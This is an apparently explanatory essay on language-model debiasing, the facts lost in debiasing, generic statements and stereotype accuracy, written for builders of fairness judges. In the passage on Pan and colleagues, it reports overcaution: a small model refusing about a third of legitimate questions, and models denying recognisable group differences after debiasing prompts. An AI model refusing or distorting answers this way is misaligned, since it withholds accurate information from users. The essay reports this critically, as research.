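Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, use an idea from the psychology of judgement to propose why models deny differences they can recognise. The idea is that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. To say whether employers should recruit more Black college teachers, a model has to work out whether Black people are underrepresented in the job and what follows from that. They suggest that the model instead falls back on the easier answer of treating everyone the same.

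Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to split the task into two steps. The model first reads two principles of justice from the philosopher John Rawls and decides whether the case calls for equal treatment or for attention to group differences. It then answers the original question in light of that decision. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, using the four normative benchmarks from Wang and colleagues.

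The two-step method had the best DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The methods it was compared with included one that gave models a pair of worked examples from the same benchmark. The results for GPT-5.6-Luna, in percent, show both the benefit and the drawback.

| Benchmark | DiffAware, direct answer | DiffAware, after self-debiasing | DiffAware, two steps | All answers correct, direct answer | All answers correct, two steps |
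|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2 | 0.8 | 41.9 | 57.1 | 68.9 |
| Offensive phrases | 27.1 | 12.0 | 43.6 | 59.5 | 68.9 |
| Affirmative action | 76.8 | 24.8 | 89.7 | 60.4 | 51.9 |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8 | 11.6 | 55.8 | 67.9 | 60.5 |

The self-debiasing column averages the scores from three follow-up prompts, one of which only repeats the question. Each prompt lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's DiffAware score on every benchmark, so the problem Wang and colleagues found with debiasing prompts has not disappeared in newer models, at least for questions about values.

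The two-step method raised DiffAware on all four benchmarks but lowered overall accuracy on two of them. On affirmative action, GPT-5.6-Luna's first step classified group differences as relevant in 96.7 percent of cases, when the correct figure was 50 percent. Several smaller models did so in every case. A model that always recommends helping the disadvantaged group gets half of these questions right, and six of the ten models scored within about two and a half points of that, having largely replaced one shortcut with another.

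Zhang and colleagues also studied neurons, the small computing units inside a network, in seven of the smaller models. They gave each model the same question twice, once with the correct first-step verdict and once with the opposite one, and recorded which neurons' responses differed most. Then they switched off the 100 neurons in each layer with the largest differences and reran the affirmative action questions.

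Switching off the neurons linked to group differences reduced correct answers by 14.2 percentage points in cases where the groups differed. Switching off those linked to equal treatment reduced correct answers by 20.4 points in cases where they didn't. Switching off the same number of random neurons reduced correct answers by only 1.4 and 0.4 points, respectively. The equal-treatment neurons were also fewer and more often active together, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that equal treatment is the easier principle to apply. When the models answered directly, six of the seven favoured equal treatment in more than 70 percent of cases.

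This is good evidence that the neurons affect the answers, but weaker evidence that models replace a hard question with an easy one. The researchers found the neurons by changing a single word in the prompt, "liberty" or "difference", so the neurons may mainly help the model follow that word.

Another of their experiments fits the theory poorly. On the questions about harmful assumptions, the two-step method raised GPT-5.6-Luna's DiffAware score from 17.2 to 41.9 percent. The score still reached 37.4 percent when the researchers replaced every first-step verdict with the wrong one, so most of the gain did not depend on correctly recognising that the groups differed. Reading Rawls's principles or answering in two turns may have helped by itself.

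How a model is asked also seems to matter. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, had models classify questions from all eight benchmarks by whether a correct answer required recognising a group difference. The small Llama 3 model answered yes for 88.6 percent of them, although yes was correct for only 50.2 percent, so it overstated the relevance of group differences rather than ignoring them. A developer who adds a step asking whether group membership is relevant may find that the model almost always answers yes.

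Zhang and colleagues left out the four factual benchmarks because a wrong answer there could come from missing knowledge. This avoids a confound, but it also removes the cases most similar to a deleted crash rate. The substitution theory would explain very well why a model that has learned that women are overrepresented in a job states that they are not after a debiasing prompt, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that case.

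### Facts lost when developers change the model

Prompts are easy to remove, but changes to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, affect every later answer. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) measured how much factual information such a change removes along with stereotypes. They gave models prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because" and "The king laughed because", and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. A strong preference for "he" reflects a stereotype in the first prompt, since salespeople can be of either sex, but is correct in the second because a king is male.

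To separate the two influences, they fitted this equation across many words:

y = aₛxₛ + a_f x_f + b

Here y is the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she". The values xₛ and x_f rate how male or female a word is by stereotype and by fact, and b is any general preference for one pronoun. The size of aₛ therefore shows how strongly stereotypes affect the model, and a_f does the same for facts. An ideal method would bring aₛ to zero and leave a_f alone. For Llama 3 8B the results were:

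| Version of the model | Stereotype effect (aₛ) | Factual effect (a_f) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| After DAMA, an earlier debiasing method | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| After 2DAMA, the new method | 0.140 | 0.209 |

DAMA removed 74 percent of the stereotype effect and 73 percent of the factual effect. It finds patterns in the model's internal activity that link professions to gendered words, and removes them. If the model represents the fact "king is male" and the stereotype "salesperson is male" in overlapping ways, removing the stereotype weakens the fact. Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that facts survive intact if the two signals are fully separate, but concede that this is unlikely in a real model.

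2DAMA is designed to preserve the patterns that carry factual information about gender. It kept 63 percent of the factual effect, but in doing so left more than half of the stereotype effect in place.

DAMA lowered the model's accuracy by 2.5 and 1.8 percentage points on the two parts of ARC, a general test made up of school science questions. A developer who checked only these scores might conclude that the model had kept its knowledge, even though it had lost most of its sensitivity to factual gender.

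Broader tests of older debiasing methods give mixed results. *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning* (Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues, 2025) applied several of these methods to small models and tested the models on subjects such as law, health and psychology. With Microsoft's Phi-2, 30 of 35 subject scores fell, mostly by a few percentage points. With Llama 2, about half (19 of 35) fell.

The measures of truthfulness also gave conflicting results. Retraining Llama 2 on text with the races swapped halved the truthfulness score an automatic judge gave it, but made its answers overlap more with correct answers written by humans. These results support a warning that debiasing can make a model lose knowledge, but they don't show how much is lost, or whether facts about groups are more likely to be lost than other facts.

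For images, there is a clearer estimate of the kind of error that Gemini made. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, asked image models to depict people in historical events, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States. Two methods of prompting for diversity reduced the accuracy of the groups shown by 11 percent on average. They also developed a remedy that supplies the historical facts along with the instruction to diversify.

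### From multiple choice to edited prose

Using multiple-choice questions instead of an editing task could bias the estimate in either direction. The question asks the model to judge a comparison, while editing requires it to decide whether to keep a claim. A model may know that a crash rate is true and still cut it from an article. A model that never learned the rate would fail the question but could leave the sentence unchanged, since the figure is already in the text.

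Multiple-choice tests also can't detect blurring, because none of the options corresponds to a claim like "some young drivers are at higher risk". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice results don't always carry over to other uses. Their suite leaves out medical differences, so it doesn't cover claims like the one about sickle cell disease.

Two examples come from ordinary chats in January 2025. A user asked Claude whether the army could require John to do more push-ups than Mary, and asked it not to rely on gender stereotypes. Claude replied that the basic fitness tests were now gender-neutral, which was wrong at the time. Gemini, asked for actors to play the last emperor of China without relying on stereotypes, suggested Benedict Cumberbatch. Both examples show that the problem can occur in free text, but two selected examples are not enough to estimate how common it is.

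Pan and colleagues ran the largest free-text test among these studies. They put 280 realistic questions about medicine, law, policy and education, which they wrote or gathered, to a small Llama 3 model before and after training it to recognise legitimate group differences. The untrained model refused 34.3 percent of the questions and handled group differences appropriately in 39.8 percent of its responses. After training, refusals fell to 3 percent and appropriate responses rose to 77.5 percent. Training therefore seems to recover much of the information that such a model withholds, though the ratings apply to whole responses and don't show which facts each one contained.

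As a side effect of the training, the model's explanations on the multiple-choice questions became more harmful in 435 of 1,624 cases before a final repair stage. In Pan and colleagues' example, a model correctly accepts that a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic to run its religious education, but justifies this by claiming that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. The repair stage cut the number of harmful cases to 119, but it used the same test questions, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

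Automatic judges then had trouble telling the repaired answers from hateful ones. On a separate test about hate speech, people reviewed a small set of the trained model's outputs that a detector had flagged and found more than 83 percent harmless, often because the text named a group neutrally or quoted an insult to reject it. A rewriter that relied on this detector would tend to remove some of the facts and rebuttals that the training had restored.

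None of these studies counts how many of the true claims about groups in a passage of prose remain after a rewriter has edited it. The closest is *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing* (2024), which describes a set of facts for testing models after researchers have edited stereotypes out of them. One of these facts is that Christians commemorate the resurrection of Jesus at Easter. A debiased model should retain that fact, but a judge is unlikely to consider it unfair, so a model could retain every fact of this kind and still delete a group's crash rate from a passage.

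## Work out what the sentence claims

Anyone counting the true claims that survive an edit first has to decide what each sentence claims. This is easy for B, which gives its figures, year and denominator. It is much harder for A, "Young men are reckless drivers", because A is a generic, and people could agree on how every young man drives and still disagree about whether A is true.

### Why counting does not settle a generic

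Most people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1 percent of mosquitoes do (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022, *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*). Most people reject "books are paperbacks", although "books are usually paperbacks" is true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Generic Generalizations*). A generic therefore can't simply mean the same sentence with "usually" or "most" added.

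No other threshold works either. People accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female". Only female ducks lay eggs, so at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs. Any threshold low enough to make the first sentence true would therefore make the second true too.

The pattern in how people judge these examples is real, but a grader shouldn't expect every reader to follow it. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought* (Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 70 to 77 percent of participants accepted sentences like "sharks attack bathers". *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) reports a survey in which fewer people endorsed some of the standard examples than linguists had supposed.

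A test that goes back to the linguist Greg Carlson separates generics from statistical claims by whether the sentence can answer the question "How many?" If someone asks how many ravens are black, "most ravens are black" is an answer, but "ravens are black" is not. By this test, B is a statistical claim and A is a generic.

Sentence D needs a different question, because "more common among Black than White newborns" gives no share for either group. It does state which group has the higher rate, and two counts would settle that. So it is more useful for a grader to ask whether a table of counts could show whether the sentence is true, without deciding anything more about what it means.

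Grammar is a poor guide to whether a sentence generalizes about a group. "Young men blocked the bridge last night" has the same bare plural as A, but it reports what some particular men did. One way to tell the two apart is to substitute a wider group. "Young men blocked the bridge" implies that people blocked the bridge, but "young men are reckless drivers" doesn't imply that people are reckless drivers. Generics can also be singular, as in "a boy doesn't cry". A judge that relies on bare plurals, one of the signs listed in Pawar and colleagues' prompt, could therefore flag a news report and miss a stereotype written in the singular.

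### What could make a generic true

Inductivist theories, as Cohen (2022) calls them in *Genericity*, hold that a generic is true when enough members of the group have the trait. In the simplest version, "enough" means more than half. Cohen's version also allows a relative reading, on which the trait only has to be more common in this group than in others. This explains why someone might accept "Bulgarians are good weightlifters" without thinking that most Bulgarians are good at weightlifting.

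Van Rooij and Schulz, in *Generics and Alternatives*, turn the comparison into a formula. For a group G, a trait f and a set of alternative groups, how acceptable the generic is depends on

P(f | G) − P(f | alternatives)

The score is the share of the group with the trait minus the share of the alternatives with it. Among young drivers in fatal crashes, 39 percent of males and 20 percent of females were speeding, so "young men speed" would score 0.19. "Canadians are right-handed" scores about zero, which explains why people reject it. But people accept the mosquito sentence, which can score no more than 0.01. To explain this, van Rooij and Schulz also take into account the trait's emotional impact.

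Another account is that a generic describes all normal members of the group, so a three-legged dog does not count against "dogs have four legs". *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* (2025) points out a difficulty: people accept "birds lay eggs" although male birds are normal and lay none. Defenders of the account reply that the sentence covers only the relevant birds, the mature females. The idea of normality causes a further problem with social groups, because a writer can use "normal" to mean "as they should be".

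The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that generics express the mind's most basic way of generalizing, which does not depend on counting. On her account, people accept a generic if the trait is characteristic of the kind, as manes are of lions, or, on very little evidence, if the trait is striking or dangerous. She suggests that it would have been too dangerous for our ancestors to wait to learn what percentage of tigers ate people. People reject "Books are paperbacks" because a soft cover is neither characteristic of books nor striking or dangerous.

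The accounts require different things of sentence A:

| Account | A is true if | A sentence that causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | More than half of young men drive recklessly | "Books are paperbacks" |
| Comparison | Young men drive recklessly more often than some other group | "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" |
| Normality | Every normal young man drives recklessly | "Birds lay eggs" |
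| Characteristic trait | Reckless driving is part of what young men are like | "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" |
| Striking trait | Some young men drive dangerously enough to be worth avoiding | "Men attack people", which many reject |

Linguists have argued over these accounts for decades, but a grader doesn't have to choose one. The grader only needs to treat each row as something a writer might mean by A or a reader might take from it. The same crash data could then support one reading and count against another.

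### How much people read into a generic

In 2010 the psychologists Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman tested generics about invented animals, so that participants couldn't draw on what they already knew. Some participants read a generic such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Others read a percentage, such as "30% of lorches have purple feathers", and judged whether the generic was true. The percentages were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

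People who read the generic statement estimated that about 95 percent of the animals had the trait, on average. People who were given a percentage first accepted the statement at a much lower level, about 70 percent on average, and sometimes accepted it when only 10 or 30 percent of the animals had the trait.

That 70 percent is the average of the levels at which people answered "true", not the threshold at which they began to do so. Someone who accepted the generic at every level would score 50, and someone who accepted it from 50 percent upwards would score 70. This scoring doesn't fully explain the gap between the two tasks, because the two averages matched for sentences with "most".

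A claim can therefore become stronger as it passes from one person to the next. A writer who knows that a minority of young men drive recklessly may honestly write A, and a reader who trusts the writer may conclude that nearly all of them do. Bian and Cimpian have since used research on generics to challenge Jussim's view that many stereotypes are accurate.

Cimpian and colleagues also found that people accepted generics more readily when the trait was distinctive or dangerous, such as fur that sheds suffocating particles. If the same were true of social groups, people would accept the most damaging generics on the least evidence.

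### Whether groups of people are different

Cella and colleagues saw grounds for three predictions about social groups. The gap might be the same as for animal species, if people reason about both in the same way. It might be larger, because people endorse stereotypes such as "boys don't cry" even though most boys cry. Or it might be smaller, because people know that members of a social group vary a great deal.

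Four preregistered studies with 665 participants in total compared invented animals with invented groups of people. The gap appeared at equivalent levels for animals and people, and it appeared for dangerous as well as neutral traits. This is fairly strong evidence that the 2010 result extends to people.

The groups in the experiments were invented, though, and readers of A have met young men. In Tessler and Goodman's model of generics, which Cella and colleagues discuss, a listener takes a generic to mean that the share of the group with the trait exceeds some unstated threshold, and uses background knowledge to guess how high the threshold is. On this model, a reader who knows many careful young men would probably infer a smaller share from A than the experiments imply, while a reader who knows none might infer a share close to what they imply.

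The evidence on danger is weaker. *Differences in the evaluation of generic statements about human and non-human categories* (Tasimi, Gelman and colleagues) starts from the observation that many people accept "sharks attack people" and reject "men attack people", although a larger share of men than of sharks attack someone. In the first experiment, each of 400 adults read one statement about an invented group of people or kind of tool, such as "30% of Krens are dangerous", then rated how true "Krens are dangerous" was from 1 to 7. Other participants read "wonderful" instead of "dangerous". A later experiment with 800 adults compared people with "things", and "dangerous" with "helpful".

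| Subject of the generic | Average rating, dangerous | Average rating, wonderful or helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Tools (first experiment) | 4.69 | 3.86 |
| People (first experiment) | 4.29 | 4.07 |
| Things (later experiment) | 4.71 | 4.36 |
| People (later experiment) | 4.50 | 4.34 |

Whether a trait was dangerous made a clear difference for tools and things, but the differences for people could have been due to chance. Tasimi and colleagues found a similar contrast with animals, and preschool children also treated generics about people differently from those about objects. Young children rarely worry about sounding prejudiced, so that worry is unlikely to explain their responses. Tasimi and colleagues suggest instead that people assume others are good deep down, which makes them reluctant to treat a threatening trait as part of what a group is.

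But the larger experiment does not establish that people and things differ. The effect of danger was statistically significant for things and not for people, but the difference between those two effects was not significant. The experiment also compared danger with praise, so it can't show whether "dangerous" has an advantage over a neutral trait.

Even if people accept generics about dangerous traits on thin evidence, they may discount these generics when they hear them. Neufeld and colleagues describe experiments in which children and adults learned either that "Glippets love to play with toys" or that "Glippets love to play with fire". Both groups were less willing to assume that a new glippet loved fire than that it loved toys. Neufeld and colleagues argue that listeners know speakers use alarming generics for rare traits, and so lower their estimates of how common the trait is. On their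 view, people who avoid sharks may be responding sensibly to a small chance of a terrible outcome, and needn't overestimate how many sharks attack.

*When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, March 2026) separates the influences that earlier experiments had mixed together. Students saw how many members of each of two alien groups had a trait, then read a generic about one of the groups. The researchers varied how common the trait was in that group, how common it was compared with the other group, and whether it was dangerous. The final analysis covered 175 students, who rated how justifiable each generic was on a scale centred on zero.

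Ratings depended mostly on how common the trait was in the group itself. The average rose from −1.31 when the trait was rare to 1.40 when it was common, and this factor alone accounted for about 66 percent of the variation. The comparison with the other group moved the average only from −0.15 to 0.11. Danger had a very small effect, and only when about half the group had the trait. Mirabile and colleagues also found an effect of danger but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated it.

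These results fit awkwardly with a theory from three of the same researchers. Hoorens, Hermans and Bruckmüller (2026), in *Why boys cry and don't cry*, propose what they call the contextual-statistical account. It has five parts:

1. A reader may take a generic as a description or as a norm. "Boys don't cry" can mean that boys should not cry, and a reader can then endorse or reject it but cannot strictly call it true or false.
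2. A descriptive generic can be mainly about the group or mainly about the trait.
3. To judge whether a description is true, people by default compare the group with an alternative. They look at the group alone only if no alternative comes to mind.
4. The content of the sentence, stated and implied, determines how large the share or the difference has to be.
5. Context influences all of the above.

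If comparison is the default, it should have mattered more to students who saw the second group's figures. Hermans and colleagues point out that they never let the two groups differ by more than 20 percentage points, which limited how much the comparison could matter. They also told students that the study was about summarising data truthfully but briefly, and many people would hesitate to summarise "30 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other" as "this group does it".

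The contextual-statistical account suggests that people will judge A by comparing young men with young women or older drivers, and the evidence on that comparison supports A. But the experiment suggests that people will also object to A if most young men drive carefully. A grader has good reason to check both the comparison and how most young men drive.

### Whether generics spread essentialism

The more serious objection to generics about social groups is that they encourage essentialism, the belief that a group's traits come from a fixed inner nature its members share. Leslie and Haslanger both argue this, and Leslie has proposed that people use fewer of these generics.

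In the best-known experiment, Marjorie Rhodes, Leslie and Christina Tworek (2012) gave adults and children aged three and four a picture book about an invented group of people called Zarpies. One version used generics ("Zarpies sleep in tall trees"), another described one individual with the group's name ("This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees"), and a third left out the name ("This one sleeps in tall trees"). Participants then answered questions such as whether a Zarpie child adopted by other people would grow up like the birth mother or the adoptive mother. Those given the generic version gave more essentialist answers.

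Rhodes and colleagues also found that parents who were led to think of Zarpies in essentialist terms used more than twice as many generics about them when talking to their children. Together, the results suggest a cycle in which adults who hold essentialist beliefs talk in generics and their children pick up the beliefs.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul objects that the experiment compares generics only with statements about one individual. "Many Asian men are abusive to women" is not a generic, but it can suggest the same thing about Asian men as a generic would. Mentioning that a friend of a friend is Asian and abuses his wife can also suggest it, because listeners will assume the speaker had a reason for mentioning his ethnicity. On this view, the problem is linking the group to the trait at all, and the grammar adds little.

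Later experiments partly support Saul. Neufeld and colleagues report that Hoicka and colleagues (2021) compared "Zarpies sleep in tall trees" with versions using words such as "most" and "many". All versions led people to expect that a new Zarpie would sleep in a tree, but none increased essentialism. Noyes and Keil (2019) separated two beliefs that earlier studies had tended to combine. One is that a group is a real kind, so facts about one member are a guide to others, and the other is that internal, natural causes make its members alike. Generics had a large effect on the first belief and a small effect on the second. They encouraged essentialism when the trait was biological, as in "men grow beards", but not reliably when it was cultural.

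People can also understand a generic as describing a group's circumstances. One structural explanation of "girls play with dolls" is that toy shops put the dolls in the girls' section. Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo found that adults and five- and six-year-olds readily gave such explanations when the experimenters supplied suitable context. Without it, most participants attributed the behaviour to something internal to the children described, though older participants did so less often. Saul adds that critics of society need generics to describe injustice, so a general ban would deprive them of a useful tool.

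Neufeld and colleagues conclude that a generic's content and context matter more than its form. They don't deny that generics can lead to essentialism, but they note that researchers disagree about how to measure it. Some of what Noyes and Keil count as belief in a kind would count as essentialism in other studies. The evidence therefore doesn't justify deleting every generic to prevent essentialism, but it does support a closer look at A, because recklessness can easily sound like a biological trait of young men and the sentence offers no other explanation.

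### How language models read generics

A judge built on a language model is also a reader of generics, and it may not read them as people do. In the fullest comparison so far, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, had twelve models rate how acceptable generics were. They started from a formula that Ryu and colleagues had fitted to human ratings of sentences such as "ducks lay eggs":

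acceptability = −1.81 + 0.04p + 1.16v − 0.01pv

Acceptability runs from −3 to 3. The factor p is the expected chance, from 0 to 100, that a member of the group has the trait. The other factor, v, is cue validity, which also runs from −3 to 3. It measures how strongly the trait indicates membership in the group, for example how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck.

Because of the last term, cue validity matters most for rare traits. When p is 10, raising v from −1 to 2 lifts acceptability from about −2.5 (rejection) to 0.7 (mild acceptance). When p is 90, the same change lifts it only from 1.5 to 2.3.

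Cue validity differs from a difference in rates because it also depends on the size of the group. Young men could be twice as likely as other drivers to be reckless and still make up a small minority of reckless drivers. Someone who judged A by the share of reckless drivers who are young men could therefore reject it, while someone who compared rates would accept it.

The two factors affected the models' judgements much as they affect people's, though less clearly. Like people, the models were more likely to accept generics about characteristic traits, and most of the larger ones rejected "Canadians are right-handed". They could identify striking traits, but this didn't make them more likely to accept a generic. A model's own rating of the sentence's factual accuracy had the strongest influence on acceptance. Abassy and colleagues also altered the internal activity associated with each factor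 in six smaller models. In all six, the change linked to factual accuracy raised acceptance the most or tied for the most.

This suggests that a frightening trait won't by itself make a model accept a generic, which is mildly good news for graders. But a model's accuracy ratings come from its training. If a judge relies on those ratings, its verdict on A will depend on whether the model already rates A as true, and the crash data may not affect it. Abassy and colleagues did not specifically test generics about social groups, where training to avoid bias could change the ratings.

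Drawing conclusions from a generic is a separate skill. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning, where further information could overturn the conclusion. In the simplest pattern, birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety presumably flies. Kirkpatrick and Sterken count accepting inferences of this form as correct, and the models did so 80.5 percent of the time.

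The researchers then asked whether the same conclusion followed *deductively*, meaning with certainty. It doesn't, because some birds can't fly. On average, the models gave the right answer only 25 percent of the time. They may have read "birds fly" as "all birds fly", treated a reasonable guess as a proof, or tended to answer yes. When Kirkpatrick and Sterken examined the written reasoning of three models, they found errors of the first two kinds.

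Asking the models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy. Among models that had scored above 75 percent on the well-established patterns, the average drop was 11 points, although both versions of GPT-4o improved. All 28 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. A developer who has a judge explain its reasoning before labelling a sentence should still check that this helps.

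The scoring should worry anyone who builds a fairness judge, because it rewards the kind of step that makes C unfair. "Young men are reckless drivers, and this applicant is a young man, so he is reckless" has the same form as the inference about Tweety, so a model that endorses it would earn a mark on this test. The inference is reasonable for birds because nearly all of them fly and a wrong guess harms nobody, but many young men are not reckless drivers and a wrong guess can harm the applicant. Skill at default reasoning is therefore no evidence that a model will handle C well.

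Models may also overestimate how credible and widely applicable generics are. *Generics in science communication* (Peters et al., 2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret scientific conclusions. Overall, the human participants judged generics to be more widely applicable but less credible than past-tense versions of the same findings. The models rated generics as both more widely applicable and more credible than people did. A model that reads "young men take more risks" in a summary of one study may therefore miss an overstatement that a human reader would question.

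### Reading sentence A

A grader can now list what a writer might mean by A, or what a reader might take from it.

| Reading of A | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Every young man drives recklessly | One careful young man |
| Most young men drive recklessly | The share who do |
| Young men drive recklessly more often than another group | The rates in both groups |
| Reckless drivers are mostly young men | The share of reckless drivers who are young men |
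| Being a young man makes people drive recklessly | Evidence about causes |
| Enough young men drive dangerously that others should be careful | How often they cause harm, and how badly |
| Young men should drive recklessly, or real ones do | Nothing, because this is a norm |

Testing all seven readings would take too long, and a hostile grader could always find one that fails. Hardly anyone who writes A means the universal reading. It is the most tempting target because a single careful driver refutes it, but refuting it doesn't show whether the sexes differ in risk. Even the word "all" doesn't prove that the writer means a universal claim. In experiments by Leslie and colleagues, 51 percent of participants accepted sentences like "all ducks lay eggs", but only 19 percent did when they first answered a question that reminded them of the exceptions. Some participants had probably read "all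 ducks" as "all the ducks that could lay eggs".

The following procedure keeps the work manageable:

1. Check that the sentence is about the group, and not about some particular members of it.
2. Ask whether counts alone could settle it. If they could, it is a statistical claim, and the grader can write down its figures, denominator and comparison and go straight to the evidence.
3. If they could not, use the surrounding text to rule out readings. A driving manual that has just compared the sexes points to the comparison. A column that adds "it's in their blood" makes a causal claim, and a T-shirt slogan that celebrates speed may express a norm.
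4. Write down the most modest reading that the text supports, and name the comparison group. "More often than young women" and "more often than men of fifty" need different data.
5. Write down what an ordinary reader is likely to conclude. In the experiments this was that nearly all members have the trait, so "most" is already a cautious version.
6. Test both. Test a causal reading as well if the text offers a cause, or if readers are likely to supply one that would change what they do.

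Considering the modest reading helps protect true claims from deletion, because that reading may be what the writer meant. Considering what readers are likely to conclude as well protects the group, because a writer could otherwise defend almost any generic by claiming to have meant only a weak comparison, even after readers had taken it to mean something much stronger.

Suppose A appears in a driving manual, straight after a passage about sons and daughters. The grader then has two sentences to check: "Young men drive recklessly more often than young women" and "Most young men drive recklessly". B does not settle either of them, because young men also drive more miles, and a crash is not proof of recklessness. The figures on speeding come closer to settling them. They favour the first sentence but do not support the second, so a grader who recorded a single true-or-false verdict for A would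 lose one of those results.

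## Check the claim against the evidence

"Young men drive recklessly more often than young women" and "Most young men drive recklessly" need different evidence, and a general view of stereotypes can't replace it. Psychologists have been testing beliefs about groups against data for almost fifty years, and their results don't justify rejecting both sentences on the assumption that stereotypes are usually false, or accepting both on the assumption that they are usually accurate.

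### How psychologists measure accuracy

Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt, in *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy*, set out three steps needed to judge whether a stereotype is accurate. A researcher records what people believe about a group, finds an independent measure of what the group is like (the criterion), and compares the two. The criterion may be a government record such as a census, a meta-analysis that pools many studies, or self-reports from a representative sample. Finding that men and women barely differ on some trait does not refute a stereotype unless someone also asks people how much they think the sexes differ. The idea of a stereotype entered social science in 1922, but the first study to complete all three steps did not come out until 1978.

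A grader has less to do, because the belief is already written down. But the comparison can still come out well on one measure and badly on another. Jussim, in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, gives the example of a class that estimates college graduation rates for several groups. Suppose that the true rates for four groups are 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent, and that three invented students make these estimates:

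| Student | Estimates (%) | Pairs of groups in the right order | Average error | Correlation with the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every gap | 15, 35, 55, 75 | 6 of 6 | 10 points | 1.00 |
| Guesses too high | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 6 of 6 | 20 points | 1.00 |
| Mixes up neighbours | 40, 30, 60, 50 | 4 of 6 | 10 points | 0.60 |

The third column shows direction, meaning whether the student knows which group has the higher rate. The fourth shows the size of the discrepancy. The correlation measures how closely the estimates rise and fall with the true rates, from −1 to 1. Estimates that are all too high or too far apart can still correlate perfectly with the true rates, so the first two students get perfect scores despite large errors.

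Psychologists also distinguish personal accuracy from shared, or consensual, accuracy. They measure personal accuracy by correlating each student's estimates with the true rates, and shared accuracy by averaging the class's estimates first. The three students' own correlations average 0.87, but their averaged estimates correlate at 0.98 because some of their errors cancel out. High shared accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of any one person's accuracy than it seems, and a sentence in a text usually comes from one person.

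### What the studies found

Jussim counts more than 50 studies of the accuracy of stereotypes about demographic, national, political and other groups. Nearly all the correlations for shared beliefs exceed .50, as do about half of those for personal beliefs. Fewer than 5 percent of effects in social psychology are that large, which is why Jussim calls stereotype accuracy one of the field's biggest findings. Averaging inflates the correlations for shared beliefs, but those for personal beliefs are high too.

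Jussim and colleagues report average correlations of at least .70 for shared beliefs about race, ethnicity and sex in the US and Canada, and above .40 for personal ones. People were no more likely to exaggerate differences than to underestimate them. These findings are strong evidence against the old assumption that stereotypes are generally false, which several standard works in psychology stated without citing any test.

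The record is worse in other areas. Jussim names two exceptions himself:

- **National character.** Beliefs about the typical personality of a nation are almost completely inaccurate when researchers compare them with personality questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. They do much better against measures of behaviour.
- **Politics.** Americans usually know which party leans which way on an issue, but they often exaggerate the gap by half a standard deviation or more.

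Ethnic stereotypes outside North America also vary in accuracy. Beliefs about the values of different ethnic groups in Finland had little accuracy, while Danes estimated very accurately how likely members of 70 immigrant groups were to receive public assistance.

The studies also don't cover a random sample of stereotypes. Researchers can test a belief only when there is a criterion to check it against, so the averages describe beliefs about graduation rates or jobs better than beliefs about which group is treacherous. Even a high average doesn't show that a particular sentence is accurate.

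Two other psychologists, Alice Eagly and Judith Hall, have since reviewed the research on gender stereotypes in *The kernel of truth in gender stereotypes* (2025). According to Kara-Yakoubian's *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (2025), they found 57 studies in 27 papers published between 1975 and 2021. In 673 direct comparisons between an estimate and a criterion, 85 percent of the estimates correctly identified which sex scored higher. Across the 41 studies that allowed correlations, the average correlation was .77 for shared beliefs and .54 for individuals' beliefs.

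People judged the direction of group differences more accurately than their size. They underestimated differences in cognitive abilities, occupations and academic performance, and overestimated differences in personality, behaviour and social attitudes. Sentence A, "Young men are reckless drivers", is about behaviour, where people more often exaggerate differences.

An accuracy of 85 percent is well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, but if a grader accepted every such belief without checking, about one in seven would have the sexes reversed. The result may also be specific to gender. In the abstract, which Nuzzo reprints in *The Nuzzo Letter in the News*, Eagly and Hall connect the accuracy they found to how much daily contact men and women have with each other. Many people have no such contact with a small ethnic or religious minority.

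People can estimate group differences well when they see the facts around them, as they do with occupations. In *Gender representation begets gender representation*, participants estimated the share of men and women in 60 occupations. Their averaged estimates correlated at .89 with the actual figures, and their individual estimates at .64.

### The dispute over generic beliefs

Jussim's reviews cover research in which people give estimates about groups, but Bian and Cimpian object that stereotypes may not be beliefs about numbers. If stereotypes are generic beliefs, like "Asians are really good at math", then accurate estimates don't vindicate them, because people accept or reject generics with little regard for how many members of the group fit them. If stereotypes are statistical beliefs, they may well be accurate, but people may rely on their generic beliefs when they judge someone.

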